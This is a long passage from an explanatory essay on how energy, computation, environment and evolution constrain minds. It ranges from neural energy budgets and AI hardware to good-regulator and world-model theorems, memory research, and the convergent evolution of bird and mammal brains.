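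The earlier estimate of the energy used by spikes was too high because it was extrapolated from the squid giant axon, which wastes more energy than mammalian axons do. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* reports that the sodium entering during a spike is only 25% above the theoretical minimum. A later budget for rodents, given in *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks*, assigns about 20% of the energy to spikes and 50% to their effects on receiving neurons. Signalling still uses most of the energy, but a larger share of it goes to the effects on receiving neurons than in the earlier estimate.

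In 2003, Peter Lennie estimated that one spike in the human cortex uses about 2.4 billion ATP molecules, the figure that *Sensory Adaptation in the Whisker-Mediated Tactile System* cites. He concluded that perhaps fewer than 1% of cortical neurons can be strongly active at once. The later rodent estimate is about 119 million molecules per spike, a twentieth of his figure. Humans and rodents differ, but if human spikes use less energy than Lennie thought, his percentage is too low.

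His broader conclusion doesn't depend on exactly how much energy a spike uses. If the energy supply allows an average of four spikes a second per neuron, and active neurons fire 50 times a second, at most 8% of neurons can be active at once, even if the rest are silent. This rules out a brain in which most neurons are highly active during every thought, and gives one reason to expect attention to be selective.

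A species also cannot avoid the limit just by growing a larger brain. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* finds that each neuron uses roughly the same amount of energy across species. A brain with twice as many neurons therefore needs about twice as much energy, which the animal must get from food.

Connections also use energy and take up space. *Beyond ℓ<sub>1</sub> sparse coding in V1* cites an estimate that communication uses 35 times as much energy as computation in the human cortex. If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons had a separate fibre to every other, there would be about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> fibres. Even if each were a centimetre long and 0.3 micrometres thick, together they would fill about five million cubic metres.

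Long connections are also slow. A signal in a thin fibre without insulation travels at about one metre a second, so it takes 150 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. An insulated fibre that conducts at ten metres a second cuts this to 15 milliseconds but takes up more room. Thickening an uninsulated fibre also speeds it up, but speed rises only with the square root of diameter, so doubling it requires a fibre four times as thick, with 16 times the volume. A workable brain of human size therefore has to do most of its processing locally and reserve its fast long-distance connections for information that distant regions need.

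### What present hardware can afford

Laughlin (2013), in *The influence of metabolic energy on neural computation*, notes that any conventional computer gives off heat as it computes, so energy supply and cooling limit its processing power. This limit is looser for computers than for brains, because an operator can add chips and a power line, whereas an animal has to carry its brain and eat enough to fuel it.

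Moving data is often a tighter limit than arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second and reads about 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its memory. A chip running a language model with 35 billion parameters of two bytes each has to read all 70 billion bytes to produce one token (a word or piece of a word) for one user. The H100 takes about 21 milliseconds to read them and about 0.07 milliseconds to do the arithmetic, so its processor is idle more than 99% of the time. Nvidia's later Blackwell chips improved both speeds but left the ratio between them about the same.

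Engineers get round this by serving many users each time they read the parameters. They also divide some models into "experts" and run only a few of them for each token, which resembles the sparse activity of the brain. *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems* raises the same problem for chips modelled on neurons, because a design whose arithmetic fits the power budget still needs power for communication and memory access.

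Signals travel far faster in a data centre than in a brain, but processors are also faster than neurons. Light in an optical fibre crosses 100 metres in half a microsecond, during which a processor running at two billion cycles a second completes 1,000 cycles. A neuron takes about a millisecond to fire, and a signal on a fast nerve fibre crosses the brain in the time it takes to fire about 15 times. Relative to the speed of the parts, signals take much longer to cross the data centre than the brain, so a very large artificial mind would also have to do most of its work locally.

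### Problems that are too hard in general

More speed does little for some problems. If a planner has ten possible actions at each step, there are 10<sup>20</sup> possible sequences of 20 steps. Checking them all at a billion per second would take more than 3,000 years, and a machine ten times as fast could look only one step further in the same time.

A problem with an enormous number of options can still be solved quickly. A satnav, for example, finds the shortest route through a road network without checking every route. Other problems seem to have no fast method. Exact probabilistic inference, which means working out how likely each possible cause is from the evidence, is NP-hard in general. A fast method that always worked would also provide fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists,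 but nobody has proved it. Planning in general is at least as hard, and no program can solve some forms of planning with incomplete information and no time limit in general, however long it runs.

Approximation helps, but even a guaranteed approximate answer is NP-hard to find in general, so a workable mind also has to restrict the problems it tries to solve. For example, thirty symptoms, each present or absent, can occur in about a billion combinations. A doctor who assumes the symptoms are independent once the disease is known needs only 30 probabilities for each disease. This makes diagnosis fast, but the doctor will make mistakes when one symptom causes another.

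These results concern the worst case, so they don't show that any particular task in nature is hard. They do rule out a mind that solves every problem of inference or planning exactly and quickly, unless most computer scientists are wrong. They also affect some psychologists' theories that people behave "as if" they calculated the best answer, even though such theories seem to make no claim about how people do it. Van Rooij and Kwisthout examined five readings of "as if" and concluded that none avoids the problem. If no brain could calculate the behaviour in a reasonable time, the theory can't correctly describe what people do.

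### Explaining behaviour by its costs

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths turned bounded optimality into a method for psychology, which they call resource-rational analysis. A researcher specifies what a mental process is for, the environment it suits, and what its computations cost. The researcher then derives the best process under those assumptions, compares it with what people do, and revises the assumptions where the two disagree. The best computation c is the one with the highest value of

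(expected utility of the action that c recommends) − cost(c)

The method can explain some apparent errors. When people start from an arbitrary number to make an estimate, they usually end up too close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Suppose someone's first guess is off by 40 units, each correction halves the error, and they lose one point for each unit of error that remains. If they also lose one point per correction, they do best by making five corrections, which leaves an error of 1.25 units. If they lose four points per correction, they do best by making three, which leaves an error of 5 units. Both estimates are still off in the direction of the starting number, even though no other number of corrections would have given a better score.

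Critics object that, with enough freedom to choose the penalty for each correction, a researcher can make any behaviour look optimal. In the same example, a researcher could explain five corrections by assuming a penalty of one point each, or three corrections by assuming a penalty of four. Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, accepts the method but objects when researchers go on to claim that people really are resource-rational. To support that claim, he argues, they need models specified in advance, with no free parameters.

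Lieder and Griffiths reply that they assume optimality in order to generate hypotheses, and that no number of successes would prove people rational. This defends the method, but it doesn't establish that limited resources explain why the human mind is organised as it is. To establish that, researchers have to set the penalty for using resources before they look at the behaviour they want to explain. In the anchoring example, a person's five corrections imply a penalty of about one point. If errors then lose four times as many points, the same person should make seven corrections. If they still made five, that would be evidence against the model, and the researcher could not change the penalty to fit the result.

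### Three human limits, checked against the AI of 2026

Griffiths traces much of human intelligence to three limits. People live for a short time, have only one brain each, and can't copy its contents into another. He expected AI systems that escaped these limits to lack some human traits, but the systems he compared with people date from 2020 or earlier.

A human life contains fewer than a million hours of experience, and people have to learn some things much faster. Anyone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have lived to see them all. Learning from so little data requires inductive biases, which are whatever influences a learner's conclusions apart from the data. Griffiths compares the way evolution supplied them with metalearning, in which one process adjusts the starting point from which another learns. In one common method, the learner starts task t with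 weights θ and takes a single step to

φ<sub>t</sub> = θ − α∇L<sub>t</sub>(θ)

Here L<sub>t</sub> is the error on the task, ∇L<sub>t</sub>(θ) is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step. The outer process searches for the θ that minimizes the sum of the errors L<sub>t</sub>(φ<sub>t</sub>). Suppose there is one weight, its ideal value is 4 in one task and 6 in another, and each step halves the distance to the ideal. After one step, a learner that starts at 5 is half a unit away in either task, but one that starts at 0 is 2 or 3 units away.

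AI systems do not face the human limit during training. Griffiths calculated that reciting the 400 billion tokens used to train GPT-3 would take more than 5,000 years of continuous speech. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models in 2025 on about 36 trillion tokens, which would take more than 450,000 years. But a similar limit applies when people use a model. Its weights usually stay fixed, so what it can learn about a new user or an unfamiliar program has to fit into the text it can take in at once. It can keep more only if its harness, the software that manages its memory and tools, stores the information and retrieves it later. Griffiths expected machines to resemble people in cases like this, where they have to adapt quickly to individual users.

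The limit on computation also matters for machines. Griffiths observed that Go programs made moves that experts found alien, because the programs aimed at a small advantage many steps ahead and had no recognisable subgoal. The language-model agents of 2026 look more human in this respect, as they commonly divide a long task into smaller ones. An operator can give them more time or run more copies, but every step costs money, so their behaviour fits the idea that limited computation makes subgoals useful. However, these models also learned from human writing, which is full of plans, so they may have copied the habit. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train agents without human data and check whether subgoals become more common as the computing budget shrinks.

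Because people can't copy their brains, they depend on language, teaching and institutions to build on one another's work. Griffiths shows how a population can then carry out a computation that no member could. Suppose 50 people hold one theory and 50 hold another, and new evidence is twice as probable under the first. If people in the next generation choose teachers in proportion to how well each teacher's theory predicted the evidence, about 67 of 100 will hold the first theory. That share matches the theory's two-thirds probability under Bayes' rule, though nobody has done the calculation.

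An operator can easily make exact copies of a trained model, and each copy keeps what the original learned in training. Models trained separately can't simply exchange internal states, because the same pattern of numbers represents different things in each, so they usually communicate in text. Copies of one model could in principle share internal states, but they often use text too, because it is easier for people to check and works with any model. In this case, engineers have chosen to partly recreate the human limit of communicating through language.

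The three limits can't account for human intelligence by themselves. Griffiths notes that all vertebrates share them, yet frogs, for example, have not developed science. The limits explain why teaching and subgoals are useful, but a species also needs a way to acquire them. Among machines, he suggests, an autonomous space probe would come closest to the human situation. It would have little power for computation, few opportunities to gather data, and a slow, narrow link to Earth, so he expects it would think more like people do.

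## What does an environment require of a mind that lives in it?

A mind has to suit its surroundings as well as its energy supply. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ross Ashby considered a regulator that has to keep something steady, such as the temperature of a room, despite outside disturbances. Whether it can do so depends partly on how many different responses it has.

### Requisite variety

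Suppose a controller can turn on a heater, turn on a cooler or leave both off, and the weather is one of four kinds. The table gives the resulting room temperature in degrees Celsius.

| Weather | Heater on | Both off | Cooler on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold night | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Mild day | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| Hot day | 30 | 25 | 20 |
| Heatwave | 35 | 30 | 25 |

The controller can keep the room at 20 degrees in all weather except a heatwave, when it can only cool it to 25. If the cooler breaks, the controller has two responses left, and the four kinds of weather will produce at least two temperatures. If the heater breaks too, the four kinds of weather will produce four temperatures.

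Ashby's law of requisite variety generalises this. Provided that a given response never leads to the same outcome after two different disturbances,

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

The law concerns the number of different outcomes, regardless of which are better. With the cooler broken, the controller can limit the room to two temperatures only by running the heater on a hot day, which brings the room to 30 degrees, the same as in a heatwave. Most people would rather the controller left the heater off and the room stayed at 25, even though that adds a third temperature.

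A controller also needs information about the weather to tell which of its three responses to use. It doesn't have to store that information or predict anything, and a few reactive rules would be enough here. A deep cellar stays at about 12 degrees whatever the weather, so a controller there needs only one response, which can be to do nothing. Thick walls or a tortoise's shell can therefore remove the need for a mind with more responses.

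### Is every good regulator a model?

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that a regulator must model whatever it regulates. If so, they argued, a brain that regulates successfully and efficiently for survival must learn by forming models of its environment.

In their set-up, a system takes various states with fixed probabilities. The regulator responds to each state, possibly at random, and the state and the response together determine an outcome Z. The best regulators minimise the entropy of the outcomes,

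H(Z) = −Σ<sub>z</sub> p(z) log p(z)

which is zero if the outcome is always the same and grows as the outcomes become more varied.

To see how the proof works, suppose the controller sometimes uses the cooler on a hot day, giving 20 degrees, and sometimes doesn't, giving 25. If 20 degrees is the more common temperature overall, the controller can make the outcomes less varied by always using the cooler on hot days. An optimal controller can't be improved this way, so all the responses it uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome. It can then drop all but one of them without changing any outcome. This leaves a rule that assigns one response to each state, which Conant and Ashby count as a model of the system.

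The proof in Conant and Ashby's "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" doesn't support the word "every". They acknowledge that a regulator can be just as successful without being a model, though they consider such regulators unnecessarily complex.

The word "model" is a bigger problem. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) points out that the rule could be trivial. In the deep cellar, doing nothing in every state is optimal and simple, so that rule would count as a model of the weather while containing no information about it. Even above ground, a rule such as "hot day, cooler on" doesn't show what would happen if the controller turned on the heater instead. The measure of success is also odd, because a room always at 40 degrees has lower entropy than one that varies between 19 and 21. According to *What Does it Mean for a Neural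 Network to Learn* (2025), the theorem relies on premises that are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

Control engineers have a related result, the internal model principle, which makes a stronger claim but has a narrower scope, because it concerns perfect regulation, which few animals need. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarises it, a controller that regulates perfectly against a class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them. For example, a stabiliser that perfectly cancels a regular swell must contain something that oscillates at the same frequency.

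Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, change the definition of a model to restore the claim that every good regulator has one. They prove that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment that change in a way that fits the evidence from its sensors. Suppose that a room is always between 18 and 21 degrees when the heater is on, and between 19 and 22 when it is off. An observer can interpret "on" as a belief that the temperature is in the first range and "off" as a belief that it is in the second. When a sensor reading switches the heater, the belief changes to fit that reading.

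However, the model may be trivial. A doorstop holds a door open, but it has only one state, so an observer can credit it with only one belief, which never changes. A detective, by contrast, changes state with every clue. Virgo and colleagues say that the model belongs as much to the observer as to the system, so their theorem applies to every good regulator, but we learn little from it about how any of them is organised.

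### Coping with change

Richens and Everitt ask what an agent must know to stay competent when its environment changes. They measure competence by regret, the amount by which the agent's expected score falls short of the best possible.

Imagine a farmer who can't see the sky and decides each evening whether to cover the crops. The farmer earns a point for covering them if there is a frost, or for leaving them uncovered if there isn't. A researcher asks what the farmer would do if a machine were going to freeze the field with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the natural chance of frost is p, the total chance is q + (1 − q)p, and the farmer should cover the crops once this exceeds one half. If the farmer starts covering them at q = 0.375, the researcher can work out that p is 0.2.

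The researcher next asks the same questions about a night when a second machine has cleared the clouds. If the farmer now switches at q = 1/6, the chance of frost under a cleared sky must be 0.4. The farmer's decisions therefore contain the information that removing the clouds doubles the chance of frost. A record of past weather might not show this, because clear skies and frost could occur together for some other reason, such as a change of wind.

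Richens and Everitt prove that this method works in general. If an agent makes the best decision under every mixture of a large set of interventions, its decisions determine the causal structure and probabilities of all the variables that affect its score. If the agent's regret is small, the method recovers an approximate causal model, which has errors roughly proportional to the regret and may miss weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to make good decisions under these interventions.

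The theorem's assumptions are strong. The agent has to cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, though it may know which intervention has occurred. The best decision must depend on the environment, and the theorem excludes a few finely tuned environments in which a variable makes no difference to the expected score. The agent's decision also mustn't alter the conditions that determine its score. The farmer meets this requirement because covering the crops doesn't affect the frost, but an animal that digs a burrow or chases prey fails to meet it. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to some sequential decisions in which actions do affect the environment.

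A doctor comes closer to the required competence than most agents. Richens and Everitt imagine a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a particular treatment. The doctor can't experiment on the patients to find out what has changed, so to make good decisions the doctor must already know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. But a real doctor copes with only some changes. The theorem suggests that such a doctor has only part of the causal model, though it doesn't give a precise measure.

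### Reaching many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the agent's goals. The environment has a finite number of states, and the probabilities of moving between them never change. The agent can see which state it is in and can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The agent's policy is deterministic, so the goal and the history together determine its action. For every goal of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

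Suppose P is the true probability that a particular action in one state leads to another particular state. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone with access to the agent's policy can estimate P with an error of at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If P is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.22 for goals of 11 steps, 0.07 for 101 steps and 0.007 for 10,001 steps. An agent that can achieve very long goals must therefore contain accurate information about its environment, but the guarantee is weak for short goals. The agent may also remain ignorant of rare events, because an error of 0.01 is large compared with a probability of 0.001.

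The proof, like the farmer example, relies on finding where the agent switches. Suppose robot B, the vacuum cleaner with a map, gets onto a thick rug in 30% of its attempts. A researcher lets it choose between two goals, succeeding at most r times in ten attempts or succeeding more than r times. The robot must first turn left if it chooses the lower range and right if it chooses the higher one. It has a 38% chance of succeeding at most twice and a 65% chance of succeeding at most three times, so an optimal robot turns right when r is 2 and left when r is 3. The researcher can infer from this switch that the robot's success rate is around 30%, without watching any attempts.

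Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents mastered longer goals. This suggests that the method can work even when agents fail at some goals, although an environment with 20 states is a very limited test.

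The result does not apply to an agent with only immediate goals. Suppose robot B only has to be on the rug after its next move, and can approach it forwards or backwards. To do as well as possible, it only needs to know which approach is more likely to work. It will make the same choice whether the chances are 90% and 20% or 2% and 1%, so neither number can be worked out from its choice. Richens and colleagues prove that no method can recover useful limits on the probabilities from the policy of an agent that is optimal only for goals like this. Goals with several steps reveal more because the agent has to compare different numbers of successes and failures.

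*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that the choices can be much simpler. A researcher can ask the robot to choose between succeeding at the first attempt and failing the first s attempts. At a success rate of 30%, the robot has a 34% chance of failing three times in a row and a 24% chance of failing four times. An optimal robot therefore chooses the failures when s is 3 and the success when s is 4. Only success rates between about 28% and 32% would produce both choices.

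Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, if δ is below one half, and to agents that can't fully observe their environment. The second extension covers even agents that see nothing useful, because the goals refer to the true state of the world and have no deadline. Such an agent can fulfil them by wandering at random until it has made enough attempts, and it needs to know the odds only to make the first choice. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer instead to what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false. Animals nearly always face such a penalty, so it isn't clear how much of the result applies to them.

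Other work tries to make the assumptions more realistic. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) requires good performance on average instead of on every goal. Its method recovers the effects of actions but not, in general, counterfactuals, such as whether the robot would have reached the rug if it had turned left a minute ago. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) objects that general agents are usually near-optimal only at critical points. A robot might navigate doorways very well but the middle of a room poorly. Its behaviour could then fit several models of the room, including false ones, so that behaviour supports claims only about the doorways.

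### Information without a separate model

These theorems show that a capable agent contains certain information, but not how the agent stores or uses it. Richens and colleagues say their proof doesn't show that the agent uses a world model to plan.

A researcher could estimate robot B's success rate from a table that lists the robot's first turn for every value of r. But the table contains no probabilities, and no part of the robot predicts what will happen at the rug. The researcher has an algorithm for extracting a prediction from the table, which the robot may lack. Without it, the robot couldn't use the table to answer someone who asked how many attempts it would probably need.

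People can easily misunderstand each other because they use "world model" in different ways. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term covers learned simulators and video generators, and that even a policy can count as containing an implicit model. An engineer who says an agent has no world model because it contains no simulator, and a theorist who says it has one because probabilities can be extracted from its policy, could both be right.

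Such a table would be too large for a very general agent, as it was for the robot with 300 sensors. Even with only 20 states and 5 actions, there are more than 10<sup>120</sup> possible choices between two goals of two steps each. The agent could instead have an explicit world model and a planner, or it could be a trained network that spreads the same information over many connections that also do other jobs. To find out which, researchers have to look inside the agent. For example, they can change one component and check whether all the decisions that depend on a particular fact change together.

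The requirement extends to memory. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* considers environments that have the same structure but differ in some hidden factor. For instance, a robot might clean several offices that are identical except for how slippery their floors are. It has to infer how slippery the floor is from its first few skids, so its memory must preserve that information. It could store this as an explicit estimate of friction, or only as a changed internal state that makes it brake earlier.

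### Forgetting at the right rate

A finite memory has to be selective, so it helps to know what the agent will probably need again. In *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991), Anderson and Schooler used three sources (*New York Times* headlines, parents' speech to children, and email) to measure how the chance of a word or correspondent reappearing depended on past appearances.

The chance fell steeply at first and then more and more slowly. The odds of reappearance after a time T roughly followed a power function,

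odds = A × T<sup>−b</sup>

where A and b are constants. Under this function, the odds fall by the same proportion every time T doubles. If b is 1, for example, a word last seen two days ago has half the odds of a word last seen yesterday, but it takes a further two days for the odds to halve again.

Human forgetting has a similar shape. In the 1880s, Hermann Ebbinghaus learned lists of nonsense syllables and measured how much effort he saved when he relearned them later. He saved 58% after about 20 minutes, 44% after an hour, 34% after a day and 21% after 31 days. Some psychologists had proposed an exponential curve, in which memory loses the same proportion in every equal period. If Ebbinghaus had kept forgetting at the rate of the first hour, he would have saved almost nothing after a day. A power function fits much better. With b at about 0.13, it passes through his first and last results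 and predicts a saving of 33% after a day.

Anderson and Schooler found that memory also matched the environment in how it responded to the frequency and spacing of past exposures. People remember material for longer if they study it at intervals instead of all at once. Similarly, a name that has appeared in the headlines every month for a year is more likely to return after a quiet month than one that appeared only during one busy week. Anderson and Schooler also treated the present context as evidence of what a person will need to remember. A conversation about an election makes the word "ballot" more likely to come up, even if nobody has used it for months.

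The match supports the idea that memory is adapted to how likely people are to need a piece of information, but the shape of the curve is weak evidence about mechanism. If some memories fade quickly and others slowly, their average can resemble a power function even though each one fades exponentially. People also produced all three sources, and journalists and parents may mention recent things partly because they remember them better. If so, human memory has helped shape the statistics it seems to match. A better test would use events that don't depend on human memory, such as which trees bear fruit from week to week.

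### When learning is worth having

An animal can inherit a preference or learn one, and which is better depends on how the environment changes. Suppose one of two foods is the better choice in a fraction f of generations, and an animal's early experience points to the better food with probability r. An animal that inherits a preference for the food that is usually better will choose correctly with probability f, while one that follows its experience will do so with probability r. Learning is therefore better only if r is greater than f, and if learning has other disadvantages, r must be higher still.

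A changing environment favours learning only if experience is reliable. If the better food changes at random from one generation to the next, f is 0.5, and an animal with reliable experience benefits from learning. If experience is also no better than chance, r is 0.5 too, and learning has no advantage. Learning also has no advantage when the better food is always the same.

The biologists Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens tested this on fruit flies in an experiment published in 2009. They let flies experience two media, one containing the bitter chemical quinine, and later gave them a choice of where to lay their eggs. The researchers controlled which choice was best by deciding which eggs to raise. For 30 generations, they varied across populations how reliable the flies' experience was and how stable the best choice was. Learning evolved when experience was reliable and the best choice kept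 changing, while selection worked against it when experience was unreliable and the best choice was stable.

In a later experiment, Dunlap and Stephens paired quinine with either a colour or an odour and varied the reliability of each pairing. After 40 generations, flies from populations in which odour had been the reliable signal learned better from odour and less well from colour. The reverse happened where colour had been reliable. *Origins of Knowledge* cites this as evidence that the reliability of past associations shapes what a species can learn. Selection seems able to adjust learning separately for different kinds of evidence, at least in flies, rather than only increasing or decreasing a single ability to learn.

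These experiments are stronger evidence of cause and effect than the comparison between memory and headlines, because the researchers set the reliability themselves. But they involve far simpler choices than most animals face, and they don't show how many separate adjustments could evolve in an animal that has to learn thousands of things.

### Does complexity explain why minds exist?

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed a general answer in his 1996 book *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature*. According to his environmental complexity thesis, the function of cognition is to enable an agent to deal with complexity in its environment. Complexity here means variety, so an environment whose conditions differ across places or times is more complex than a uniform one. The thesis resembles Ashby's law, with evolution supplying the responses. A review in Times Higher Education points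 out that the thesis doesn't depend on any theory of how the cognitive machinery works.

The environmental complexity thesis can't mean that variety always produces cognition. In *Environmental predictability drives different routes to adaptation*, fruit flies exposed to predictable temperature changes evolved better survival in the heat, while those exposed to unpredictable changes evolved different reproductive strategies. Neither adaptation required a better brain. Seth's *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis* distinguishes complex behaviour from complex mechanisms and connects both with variability in the environment. A simple mechanism can produce complex behaviour in complex surroundings, as when a simple robot bounces around a crowded room.

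Regularity matters as well as variety. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, contrast the thesis with signal detection theory, in which cognition uses biases to exploit regularities. Suppose a hawk causes one rustle in 20, fleeing uses one unit of a bird's energy, and failing to flee from a hawk is as bad as losing 100. Ignoring a rustle loses the bird five units on average, so it should flee every time, even though there will be no hawk 95% of the time. It can use this rule only because hawks cause a steady proportion of rustles. Learning and memory would be useless in an environment with no regularities, however varied it was.

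Keijzer and Arnellos (2017) argue in *The animal sensorimotor organization* that the environmental complexity thesis may be less suited to explaining where the basic organisation of the animal body came from. People usually apply the thesis to multicellular animals that already move around in a varied world. An early animal first had to coordinate its own cells well enough to move as a unit. That problem arises inside the body and would exist even in quite uniform surroundings.

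Organisms choose and alter their environments, but the thesis also makes the environment sound like something that exists before the organism and creates problems for it. A worm that stays underground avoids most changes in the weather, and a beaver that builds a dam gets a pond with a steadier water level. In terms of Ashby's table, they reduce the number of disturbances instead of adding responses. An organism's abilities can also make its environment more complex. An animal that evolves the ability to fly will encounter many more places, predators and kinds of food. According to Nautilus, Godfrey-Smith's more recent book *Living on Earth* treats organisms as causes in evolution as well as results of it.

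A defender can reply that a beaver needs cognition to build the dam, so it is still dealing with environmental complexity. But if the thesis counts every condition that matters to an animal as complexity, and every useful thing the animal does as dealing with it, no observation could contradict it. To test the thesis, researchers need a measure of variety that doesn't depend on the animal's abilities, such as how much the temperature and food supply change in an area. They could then compare related species that moved into more or less varied areas, and check whether the change in habitat came before the change in cognition.

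## Do minds with separate origins come out alike?

If an environment requires a trait of every mind in it, unrelated minds in similar environments should share that trait. In convergent evolution, separate lineages arrive at similar designs, as octopuses and mammals did with camera-like eyes. Solé and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the crowded regions of their maps, where many systems share a combination of traits.

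Suppose a feature appears in 80% of lineages if their niche favours it and in 10% if it doesn't. Finding the feature in one lineage multiplies by eight the odds that the niche favours it, and finding it in two independent lineages multiplies them by 64. But if both lineages inherited it from a common ancestor, it arose only once, and the second lineage shows at most that the feature was worth keeping or hard to lose.

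The inference also depends on how coarsely we describe the feature. Nearly every animal has cells that pass on signals from its senses, whatever its niche, so finding such cells in a hundred lineages would be no evidence about the niche. A description that included every connection between an animal's cells would fit only that animal. Researchers who choose a description after seeing the animals can easily find matches. In the example, two lineages have a 1% chance of sharing a feature that their niche doesn't favour, so someone who checks 100 such features should expect about one match.

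Even when minds with separate origins do match, their niches may have little to do with it. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) quotes the neurobiologist Fernando García-Moreno, who compares brains to pyramids. He says people in Egypt and South America built pyramids independently because a tower would have fallen down. A physical limit like this can produce the same design in many different niches.

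### Birds and mammals

The last common ancestor of birds and mammals was a lizard-like animal that lived about 320 million years ago. Today, ravens plan for the future, crows count and use tools, and chickadees remember where they hid tens of thousands of seeds. Onur Güntürkün, who studies bird brains, told Quanta Magazine that a bird with a 10-gram brain does "pretty much the same" as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram brain. Güntürkün (2020) explains that birds compensate for their small brains by packing neurons much more densely. But his comparison of abilities is coarse. A chickadee's memory for seeds doesn't show that it could remember other things equally well.

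Birds and mammals both rely for these abilities on the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. Most of a mammal's pallium is neocortex, a sheet with six layers of neurons. A bird's pallium consists of clumps of neurons, many of them in a large region called the dorsal ventricular ridge, or DVR. The connections are more alike than the shapes. In both groups, input neurons receive sensory signals through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and pass them to integrating neurons. Output neurons then send the results to other parts of the brain. In mammals these three types of neuron lie mostly in different layers, and in birds they lie in different clumps.

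Harvey Karten mapped these connections in the 1960s and concluded that birds and mammals had inherited the circuit from their common ancestor. Luis Puelles later compared embryos and found that the neocortex and the DVR grow from different parts of the pallium, so he concluded that they had evolved separately. In February 2025, *Science* published three studies that examined the question with newer methods.

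Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, worked out when the neurons at each station of a sensory circuit form. On the fourth, sixth or eighth day of development, they injected chick embryos with a chemical that marks newly made cells, and later checked where the marked neurons had settled. In the chick's DVR, the input neurons form first, and the last neurons to form play no part in the circuit. In mice, other cortical neurons form before the input neurons, and the last to form become integrators. A second bird circuit, in a region called the hyperpallium, follows neither order, because neurons that form at the same time end up at all three stations.

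Geckos seem to combine the two patterns. Their layered cortex develops in roughly the same order as a mouse's, and their DVR develops like a chick's. But the gecko evidence comes from only eight embryos, too few for statistical tests.

Rueda-Alaña and colleagues also grouped young chick and mouse neurons by which genes were active in them. Four of the six groups of excitatory neurons, which stimulate other neurons, came almost entirely from one species, but none of the four groups of inhibitory neurons did. The two species therefore seem to have inherited similar inhibitory neurons, while most of their excitatory neurons have diverged.

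Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that the circuits evolved separately and converged. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that a circuit inherited from a common ancestor must still develop in the same way in both descendants. But development can also evolve, so two species might keep an old circuit and change how they build it. In support of their assumption, the researchers cite the cerebellum, which has kept both its circuit and its order of development across mammals, birds and reptiles. That is a good precedent, but one brain region isn't enough to show that the assumption holds for every inherited circuit.

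The other two studies found more resemblance. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2025) compared gene activity across the whole pallium in chickens, mice and reptiles. It found that neurons in the mesopallium, part of the bird's DVR, resemble neurons in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues, 2025) found the same resemblance in enhancers, the stretches of DNA that control when genes are active. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues also noticed it, as the one exception among the excitatory neurons they studied.

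Researchers disagree about what the resemblance means. In an earlier version of their paper, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2024) called it a previously unknown homology, meaning that birds and mammals inherited these neurons from a common ancestor. In the published abstract, they say only that the neurons' gene activity is "akin" to that of their mammalian counterparts. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues would count similar cells with different developmental origins as convergent. Even if birds and mammals inherited these neurons, they use them differently. Many of the matching mouse neurons send signals to the thalamus, but the bird neurons mostly connect to other parts of the forebrain.

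The teams also differ over intermediate progenitors, cells that divide to increase the number of neurons in the developing mammalian cortex. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues found a few cells in chicks with some of the same characteristics, but no clear equivalent. In their 2024 version, Zaremba and colleagues reported a clear match and inferred that the common ancestor already had such cells. Both teams think these cells contribute less in birds than in mammals.

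Zaremba and colleagues also found convergence within a single bird brain. Neurons in the hyperpallium and in the nidopallium, another part of the DVR, come from different regions of the embryo and start out distinct, but some are almost indistinguishable in adult chickens. The team identified 12,595 stretches of DNA that were more accessible in some cell types than in others, but found no significant differences between matching neurons from the two regions. They suggest that heavy sensory input after hatching completes the change. If cells in one animal can become this similar by doing similar jobs, a resemblance between neurons in adult birds and mammals is weak evidence that both inherited the same cells.

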